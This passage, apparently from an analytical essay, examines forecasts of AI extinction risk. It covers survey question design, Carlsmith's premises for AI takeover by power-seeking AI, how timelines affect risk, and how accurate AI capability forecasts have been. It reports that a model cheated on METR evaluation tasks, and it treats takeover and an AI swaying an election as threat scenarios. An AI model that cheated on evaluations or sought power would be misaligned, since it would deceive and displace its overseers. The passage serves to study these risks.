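But a catastrophe is probably more likely to lead to extinction in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Panellists mentioned engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, and an AI out of human control. The first three could kill billions of people and still leave many alive, and they need only the kind of AI found in the slow scenario. An AI that could track down the survivors would need abilities closer to those in the rapid scenario. If a catastrophe led to extinction 10% of the time after slow progress and 30% of the time after rapid progress (both numbers are invented), the risks of extinction would be 0.2% and 3%. Rapid progress would then multiply the risk of extinction by fifteen, although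 it multiplies the risk of catastrophe by only five.

There is very little evidence for choosing between such ratios. Arvind Narayanan advises the panel and considers it extremely valuable, but he rejects this kind of estimate. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), he and Kapoor republished their earlier criticism and wrote that today's estimates are no more rigorous than those from 2024.

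### How likely is rapid progress?

The worked example needs a probability for the rapid scenario. The survey instead asked experts what percentage of their panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for AI progress. Murphy and colleagues reported the answers as probabilities in November 2025, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most resemble the slow one.

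A commenter named Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, set it out in full. There were three different questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The survey asked the third question. The paper's main text reported the results as answers to the first, and a footnote described the second.

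The three have the same answer only if the whole panel is certain to choose correctly. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it if not. The expert should expect an average share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. That is the best answer when researchers score forecasts by squared error, as they did here. If they had used absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case.

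The calculation can also be reversed to infer an expert's own forecast from their answer. An expert who held these beliefs about the panel and answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. In the two-scenario example, a 4% chance of rapid progress gives a 2.3% risk of catastrophe by 2100, while a 23% chance gives 3.8%. Nobody knows how many panellists reasoned this way. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question as asking for a probability, and titotal thinks many others probably did the same, in which case the published average mixes answers to different questions.

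The researchers corrected the paper, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. They defended the question on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, which would make a direct question impossible to score, while anybody can count the panel's votes. Ezra Karger added that a panellist who would vote "rapid" whatever happened can still make a useful prediction of how the others will vote, and that the report's main findings didn't depend on this one question. titotal accepted that last point, but replied that you can't tell from one number what a person thinks about AI and what they think about the panel. Someone who answers 50% might think that rapid progress is as likely as not, or that the panel will vote at random. titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding a scorable question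 about the panel, which seems clearly better if the extra question doesn't tire people out.

The error affects how much weight to put on each Wave 9 risk estimate, but not the estimates themselves, which are conditional on a scenario having happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a later survey on when the rapid scenario will arrive.

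Panellists may also disagree about what the scenarios mean. One of the researchers said some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened by 2025, while Bouchard thought it much too ambitious even for 2030. Two people who both put the risk at 2% "if progress is slow" could therefore be imagining quite different levels of AI.

### Why reaching a milestone may not raise the risk much

If AI matched the best humans by 2030, that would remove one of the main reasons to doubt a catastrophe, which is that such systems are far off. Yet the median expert would still put the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100 at only 10%. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) shows why someone might still think the risk is that low. It breaks one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

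Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters about the same premises. Carlsmith reports their medians from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how to gain power | 65% | 80% |
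| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Building systems that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
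| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The outcome here is existential catastrophe through loss of control, so a forecast of extinction would need a seventh premise.

If somebody builds such an AI, the first premise becomes certain, and Carlsmith's product rises by about half, from 5.1% to 7.9%. It can't rise further while the other five probabilities stay the same, and this ceiling of about 8% later made him think his estimate was too low. Those five probabilities are already conditional on the AI existing, so learning that it exists is no reason to change them.

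For the superforecasters, who were more confident than Carlsmith that such AI would come, its arrival would add even less, raising their estimate by a quarter. Their first three premises together are twice as probable as Carlsmith's, but their last three are about fifty times less probable. They expect powerful AI, and they expect people to stop it before it takes over. A capability milestone is not evidence against that expectation. (Part of the gap comes from the last premise, which Carlsmith considers largely a question of ethics.)

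### When earlier arrival changes the later premises

The probabilities of the later premises are conditional only on the AI arriving by 2070. They could be higher if it arrives in 2030, for two reasons.

Faster progress raises the estimate partly because it leaves more time for a catastrophe before the deadline. If the deadline is 2070, powerful AI that arrives in 2065 has five years to cause one, while AI that arrives in 2030 has forty. Carlsmith says that a later deadline would raise his estimate. The superforecasters also gave a higher figure for a longer period. They put the chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6% if AGI arrives by 2070.

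The other reason is that people would have less time to make AI safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) offers a simple model of the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at almost everything. McAleese estimates that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 42% if superintelligence arrived in 2030 and 22% if it arrived in 2050. He stresses that both numbers are guesses, and the model assumes a constant yearly reduction for simplicity. He also thinks that safety research becomes more useful as the first superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can experiment on systems more like it. If he is right, an early arrival would remove the most valuable years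 of research, and losing each of them would raise the risk by more than an average year of research lowers it.

Zvi made a similar argument in *Quickly, There's No Time* in November 2026, after many people had moved their forecasts earlier. He thought there was a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027, and had seen no plan that would make a good outcome likely if it came that soon.

Small increases in the probabilities of several later premises can raise the estimate more than certainty about the first. Suppose that powerful AI arrives in 2030, and that the shortage of time raises Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises by ten percentage points each, to 50%, 75% and 50%. These increases are invented for illustration. Certainty about the first premise raises the estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, and the three later changes raise it to 14.3%, nearly three times the original.

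The panel's answers suggest that its experts think early arrival is dangerous in itself. In the 2023 debate, both camps gave a probability of about 90% that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. If the panel's experts agree, rapid progress by 2030 can't make the arrival of such AI this century much more likely. If rapid progress has a 25% chance and would make arrival certain, arrival would still have about an 87% chance in the other futures, so the higher chance of arrival alone would make the risk about 1.15 times as high. The experts' estimate is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, so most of the difference must come from the timing or from what else they imagine about a fast-moving world. Their written reasons support the timing explanation, since optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less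 time for policy and society to adapt.

They disagreed about whether people would react in time. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Carlsmith also expects a good number of warning shots first, so his fourth premise holds only if people fail to respond to them adequately. The panel's median expert put the chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 at 62%. The median superforecaster said 70%, although superforecasters thought a global catastrophe less likely than the experts did. Someone who believes that people learn from accidents can consistently expect more accidents and fewer catastrophes. Rapid progress would leave less time for that learning.

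The earlier arrival of advanced AI also has benefits that an estimate of AI risk leaves out. McAleese separates *state risks*, which build up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable, from *step risks*, which come from a single transition, such as the creation of superintelligence. A safe superintelligence could protect people from asteroids, pandemics and other dangers, so each year of delay adds some state risk. Natural disasters add only about 0.0001 percentage points a year, far less than the one point he thinks a year of safety research removes, but engineered pathogens and other new technologies could add much more. In his model, delay lowers the total risk only while these other dangers add less than one point a year. Faster progress may also reduce deaths from disease. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*,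 the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow.

### Do long chains understate the risk?

Multiplying many probabilities gives a small number, which critics of the method think is often too small. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get more than 53% from six premises, or 28% if they split the same argument into twelve. People may also estimate a later premise without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. By the time AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, the world has already failed to prevent a great deal, so a forecaster who still pictures today's institutions will give the next premise too low a probability. The conclusion might also be true even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith raises all of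 these problems, and adds a percentage point or two to his 5% for scenarios that don't fit the premises.

In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Eli Lifland also objects to Carlsmith's framing. Carlsmith lists what must happen for a catastrophe, but Lifland would rather list what must happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, much as the worried camp did in 2023.

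Carlsmith replies in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that it is also risky not to split a claim into premises, because this can hide how many things must be true at once. He also tried a shorter version with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak reassurance, because he had already spent a long time with the six-premise version and was trying to be consistent with it.

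The superforecasters' answers are better evidence that the problem is real. When they estimated the whole claim directly, their median was 1%, five times the 0.2% given by multiplying their medians for the six premises. Some of this gap could arise because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' own products, so the gap doesn't prove that splitting the claim into premises biased anyone's estimate. But a reader who saw only the 0.2% would have greatly underestimated the risk the superforecasters reported when asked directly.

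Carlsmith's estimate had risen above 10% by May 2022. Raising the first premise's probability to 100% would have increased the product only to 7.9%, so he must also have raised the probabilities of some later premises or given more weight to routes outside the chain of premises.

Even if the objection is right, it changes the level of risk more than it changes the proportional effect of a milestone. Suppose Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises are all too low, and the product of all the probabilities should be 20%. Certainty about the first premise would then raise the estimate to 31%, still an increase of about half. But the milestone would add 11 percentage points instead of 3, so people who think the later steps are likely have much more reason to watch for the first.

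## How accurate are near-term AI forecasts, and do they show whose long-run estimate to trust?

How far a milestone moves someone's estimate of extinction risk depends on their other beliefs, and the worried and the sceptical disagree about those beliefs. Past accuracy in predicting AI progress is little help in choosing whom to trust about 2100, because almost everyone who made checkable forecasts expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In 2022 the experts were less far off than the superforecasters, but this is poor evidence about whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

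### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. They concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four things AI systems went on to do:

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
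|---|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions from dozens of subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The experts' average was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%. Both groups were too slow, and the superforecasters were slower.

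That is a little surprising, because according to a passage that Astral Codex Ten quoted in 2023, the groups' forecasts differed little or not at all on the first three of these tests. Both accounts could be right, since the passage was about performance in 2030. Two people can expect the same score in 2030 even if one of them thinks that score is more likely to come early.

In climate technology, unlike in AI, progress was slower than forecasters expected, and experts were further off than superforecasters. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts on these questions were presumably climate specialists,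 not the same people as the AI experts. It seems that experts tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and that this expectation was correct for AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. (A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score lies from the average.) The two groups both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

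Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extending the trend.

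A good score in this tournament is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands AI. Forecasters who habitually give low probabilities to dramatic events will score well over three years in which few such events happen. The same habit leads them to give low estimates of extinction risk, whether or not those estimates are right.

### Too slow again in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters had made the same mistake before the tournament. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low, and they had considered the actual results very unlikely. By the second year the machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters'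 were still too low.

The institute's expert panel started in 2025, when all this was known, and its forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared many of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The table combines figures from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Murphy and colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

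| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days | 75% by 2030 (median expert, 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert, late 2025) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the current rate | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
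| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The programming result is less certain than it looks. The model that scored 33% solved five of 15 problems, and earlier models had between them already solved three of the 15. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. On either figure, AI had already reached the level that the median expert forecast for 2030, about five years early.

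The largest miss was in mathematics, on the Millennium Prize problems. These are seven problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one of them by 2025. That year, the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the problems by 2040. A quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

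The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the next day that it was correct. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. That is substantial help by any ordinary reading. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, hasn't decided whether to award it, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected an AI to be involved.

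A forecaster who gives 60% to something that happens has done reasonably well, but the timing was wrong. Spread evenly over fifteen years, a 60% chance is 4% a year, and most people would have put less than that in the first year, when AI was weakest. Other forecasts were no better. Todd's own forecast was 7% by the end of 2027, and the median date in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was about 2054. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

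### The task-length forecast

METR, the organisation whose evaluations both sides of the 2023 debate found informative, also publishes a measure called the *time horizon*. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in programming, and measures each task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task it should complete successfully four times out of five. The AI itself usually takes much less time than the person.

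The panel forecast this measure in a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This passed the public's forecast and came close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year. It was still the highest 80% figure in METR's data in early October, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

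The forecasters seem to have expected a slowdown. According to Metavert, METR's data show time horizons doubling about every 129 days. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours on 20 April gives about 6 hours by the end of December, which is what Todd forecast. The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours implies a doubling about every seven months. To forecast below the trend, an expert needed a reason to think progress would slow that spring.

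It has since become harder to measure how capable the best systems are. METR's uncertainty range for the Mythos figure ran from 1.6 to 6.7 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its set of tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, and Metavert notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks, so its 50% time horizon could be about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270, depending on whether METR counted the cheating as failure, left those attempts out, or counted them as success. METR considered none of these numbers robust.

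On 20 November, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes continued exponential growth in some abilities, but weaker results on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR's staff asked AI systems to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful.

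Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in earlier years may have come from systems passing through this easier range, so forecasters had some reason to expect later doublings to take longer. So far, though, extrapolating the trend has been more accurate than expecting a slowdown.

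### Why were so many people too slow?

Todd blames two errors for the inaccuracy of his early forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the faster pace continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated how benchmark scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected for both errors.

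Many superforecasters also suspected that they were seeing more of the hype that had come before earlier disappointments in AI, according to Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI and took part in the 2022 tournament. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that to someone outside the field, AI would seem to have been about 30 years away for the past 75 years. That history gave them a sensible base rate, or starting probability taken from similar past cases, but it happened to stop working just as they relied on it.

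Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement among forecasting researchers about what to learn from these wrong forecasts. Some think nothing is wrong with the usual methods, because if progress on different AI abilities is correlated, dozens of wrong forecasts may amount to one piece of bad luck, which even good forecasters sometimes have. Others suspect that starting from historical base rates works less well for AI than reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger systems on more data.

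Bad luck could explain many misses in one year more easily than misses in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, because the later forecasters had seen the earlier results and could have raised their forecasts. Even people who follow the field closely have underestimated progress. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, mostly because of AI's own contribution. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, so its lower end equals the top of Greenblatt's.

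### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasts were too optimistic. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Progress has also been slower than in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* is still one of the more accurate forecasts, and it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast for AI revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may be too high.

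Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues more broadly that the fast forecasts overstated how well AI does real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well AI does the tasks their own staff give it. AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates on METR's scale are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Naam estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high and argues that the gap is growing.

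Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. METR also says that its tasks are much tidier than real work, and that AI does worse when the work is messy. Naam's comparison therefore shows that a high score on METR's benchmark means less than many readers assumed, not that people's forecasts of the scores were too high.

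Whether AI's benchmark abilities carry over to real work may matter more for extinction forecasts than whether a particular score came early. An AI trying to take over, or a person using one to build a weapon, would face real-world conditions that are messier than a benchmark. Someone who raised their long-run estimate when AI passed a benchmark may have assumed that the ability would carry over, and it has only partly done so. Still, businesses have paid for AI sooner and workers have used it more than forecasters expected, which probably wouldn't have happened if the scores reflected no useful ability.

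Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its capabilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, but the typical forecaster greatly underestimated how fast AI's capabilities would improve.

### Did the better forecasters worry more?

The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, on a scale from −1 to 1, and none was statistically significant. The more accurate forecasters in the tournament were about as worried as the others.

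The test was too weak to show that accuracy has nothing to do with having the right view of extinction. Most of the 38 questions weren't about AI, so a participant's score depended heavily on subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons. The same advances in language models lay behind most of the AI results, so whether a participant expected those advances affected their accuracy on several questions at once. The main groups of participants were also about equally accurate, and it is hard to find out what the best forecasters believe when hardly anyone stands out.

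An invented example shows how much this could hide. Suppose that skill at forecasting AI has a correlation of 0.4 with worry about AI, but that only a tenth of the variation in people's scores reflects this skill. The rest is luck and knowledge of other subjects. The correlation between score and worry would then be only about 0.13. Among a hundred people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.2 in either direction, so researchers would probably report finding no correlation. They would probably report the same if the true correlation were −0.4, with the better forecasters worrying less.

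A strong correlation wouldn't show whose long-run estimate to trust either, because 2100 is so much further off than 2025. Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, but 2100 was 78 years away at the time of the tournament. The institute hopes to learn a little more when its next batch of questions resolves in 2030, by checking whether people who forecast well over three years also do well over eight.

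### Sixty-five to one

Someone who thinks the worried are right might object that the comparison should cover only AI, not hydrogen. On all four AI results in the 2022 table, the experts gave what happened a higher probability than the superforecasters did, by factors of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Multiplied together, these come to about 65. If an event is evidence for whoever thought it more likely, the experts seem to have earned 65 times as much trust as the superforecasters.

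Someone who trusted the two groups equally in 2022 would have put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.7%, the average of the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Weighting the experts 65 to 1 raises the estimate to just under 3%. A weighted average of the two estimates can't exceed 3%, so the argument, even if sound, doesn't support the much higher estimates that some people hold.

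The figure of 65 overstates the evidence because multiplying treats the MATH and Olympiad results as independent. A forecaster who had just learned the MATH score would have changed their forecast for the Olympiad. Multiplying overlapping indicators causes the same problem.

Suppose that both groups think each result has a 70% chance if language models improve fast and a 5% chance if they don't, and that the results are otherwise unrelated. The groups disagree only about the chance of fast progress, which experts put at 30% and superforecasters at 7%. These numbers are invented, but they give each result a probability of 24.5% from experts and 9.6% from superforecasters, close to the real averages. One result then favours the experts by 2.6 to 1, and all four together favour them by only 4.3 to 1. After the first two, even the superforecasters would be over 90% sure that progress was fast,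 so the other two add little evidence about which group to trust. At 4.3 to 1, the onlooker's estimate of extinction risk would be 2.5%.

### Being right about capability isn't being right about danger

Even a ratio of 4.3 is evidence only about who had the better idea of how fast AI would improve. Suppose an onlooker considers four views, which combine fast or slow progress with very capable AI being dangerous or mostly harmless, and gives each a 25% chance. The four results favour "fast" by 4.3 to 1 but are just as likely whether capable AI is dangerous or not. Afterwards, the two fast views have about 41% each and the two slow views about 9% each, so the onlooker's estimate of the chance that capable AI is dangerous is still 50%.

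The onlooker's estimate of extinction by 2100 may still rise, because if advanced AI is dangerous, the danger will arrive sooner. But the onlooker should change only their view of AI capability, not their other assumptions. When researchers asked the superforecasters after the tournament to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction from AI was 1%, according to Astral Codex Ten. This suggests that even if they were completely wrong about whether AGI was coming, correcting that mistake would bring them to only a third of the experts' starting estimate.

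The 2026 surveys provide a rough test of this. On METR's measure, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. Their median date for an AI that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time is 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. If their low risk estimates had come mainly from expecting slow progress, those estimates should have risen to about the experts' level. Yet a few weeks later, their median probability of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 was 2.4%, about half the experts' 5%.

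A better argument for using the accuracy of AI capability forecasts to judge forecasts of AI danger is that the same habit of thought may lie behind both. Someone who starts from how the world usually goes will expect AI to progress slowly and humanity to survive it. If this habit led to badly wrong forecasts of AI progress, which people can check, perhaps they should also trust it less on extinction, which they can't. Astral Codex Ten raises a similar concern that whatever led AI forecasting systems to underestimate AI progress may also distort their advice on how to reduce existential risk.

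The shared habit seems a fair reason to give the superforecasters' very low numbers somewhat less weight, but it doesn't show which estimate should replace them. The most successful AI forecasts mostly extended a trend, which isn't possible for extinction. People who worry about extinction rely on theoretical arguments about the goals that AI systems will have, and an AI system's gold medal in mathematics doesn't test those arguments. *AI 2027* has predicted the speed of progress well, but it may still be wrong about where that progress leads.

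People also argue about whole worldviews this way, often without probabilities to score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may kill everyone, said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky's view that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* considers the possibility that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

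The same article describes a thought experiment from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), in which an AI that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole solar system into computing hardware. In 2026 an AI helped to prove the hypothesis without doing anything like this. Bostrom was imagining an AI with vastly more power to act, though a sceptic might still call this a failed prediction. Neither the sceptics nor those who share Bostrom's concern had said beforehand how likely they thought a harmless proof was, so we can't compare their probabilities to work out how much trust to shift from one side to the other.

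In 2030, some existing forecasts could change whose long-run estimates we trust, though not all of them concern danger. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1 and a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1, but either answer would again be about capability. A question from the 2023 debate is closer to a test of danger. It asked whether an AI would deliberately sway a democratic election by 2030 without human direction. The worried gave this a 2% chance and the sceptics 0.3%, so a yes would favour the worried by almost 7 to 1. Both sides think a no is almost certain, and it would favour the sceptics by only 1.02 to 1.

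## Can people, or AI systems, give reliable conditional forecasts?

Knowing in 2030 which events have happened will help only if people can correctly judge what those events imply for 2100. Conditional forecasts are harder to make than ordinary ones, and researchers have rarely been able to check them. The evidence so far suggests that people's conditional estimates of extinction risk are very rough. These estimates often contradict the same person's other answers, and some people's estimates have shifted by more than most of the events are supposed to shift them.

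### Answers that contradict each other

The forecasters McCaslin and colleagues surveyed often struggled at first to give conditional forecasts that were logically possible. Their mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, was to judge two things more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all.

Suppose Eva puts the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will cause a deadly accident by 2030, and says she would put extinction at 5% if it did. This implies a 2% chance of both the accident and extinction, which is twice her estimate for extinction with or without an accident.

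The survey software prompted people only once per question to revise answers like Eva's, so the researchers contacted anyone whose final answers were still impossible. Eva could fix the problem by lowering the 5%, lowering the 40% or raising the 1%, but the rule doesn't show which of them was wrong. If she changes the 5% to just under 2.5%, she will pass the check but imply that extinction is almost impossible unless the accident happens first, which she probably doesn't believe.

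The check that McCaslin and colleagues describe would miss another contradiction. Suppose a worried expert puts extinction at 17%, thinks a breakthrough in AI safety is 90% likely, and would lower that extinction estimate to 5% if the breakthrough happened. Futures with the breakthrough contribute only 4.5 percentage points of risk. The other 12.5 points must come from the remaining 10% of futures, where the probability of extinction would have to be 125%.

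Groups can contradict themselves too. An undated blog post, *Forecasting the Metaculus Conditional*, describes forecasts on Metaculus about whether a change of leader would affect the chance of a war. The forecast chance of war was 5% with a new leader and 8% without one, so the overall forecast should have been between 5% and 8%, but it was 14%. This is probably because different people answered the questions, or because they were answered at different times.

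### Telling 0.1% from 0.4%

Consistent answers can still be unreliable, especially when the probabilities are very small. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, people usually ignore very unlikely events or treat them as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. A survey about extinction has to ask people to think about it, which may raise their estimates.

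Experimental economists met a similar problem when they gave people a known probability and tried to recover it from their predictions. They couldn't, because people seemed to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones. The format of the question matters too, as the institute found when it asked the public for odds instead of percentages. The institute planned to compare methods of eliciting small probabilities but doesn't seem to have published a comparison.

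Practice is unlikely to help much. If two forecasters each judge a thousand unrelated events, and one gives every event a 0.1% chance while the other gives 0.4%, the first expects one event to happen and the second expects four. The chance that none happens is 37% if the first forecaster is right and 2% if the second is. It therefore takes roughly a thousand resolved questions to tell with much confidence which forecaster is right, and nobody has a record like that on questions resembling extinction.

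People also give different answers when asked the same question twice. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study rated most of the questions twice, first quickly in the screening and then more slowly in the main survey. For events due by 2030, the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.2 for the risk if the event happened and 0.37 for the probability of the event. The median probability they gave these events rose from 12% to 23%.

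For later events, their conditional estimates were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92. Some of that stability probably comes from one person who both times thought the question about a million deaths was extremely informative. Their estimates of the probability of the later events had a correlation of only 0.5, and the median rose from 10% to 25%.

By the time of the follow-up survey on combinations of four events, two of the seven superforecasters had also raised their overall estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues say that either recent news or the exercise itself could explain the increases. Both estimates roughly quadrupled although none of the four events had happened. The group's typical answer was that such an event would multiply the risk by between 1 and 1.5. So for some people, the unexplained changes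 are larger than the effects the survey was trying to measure.

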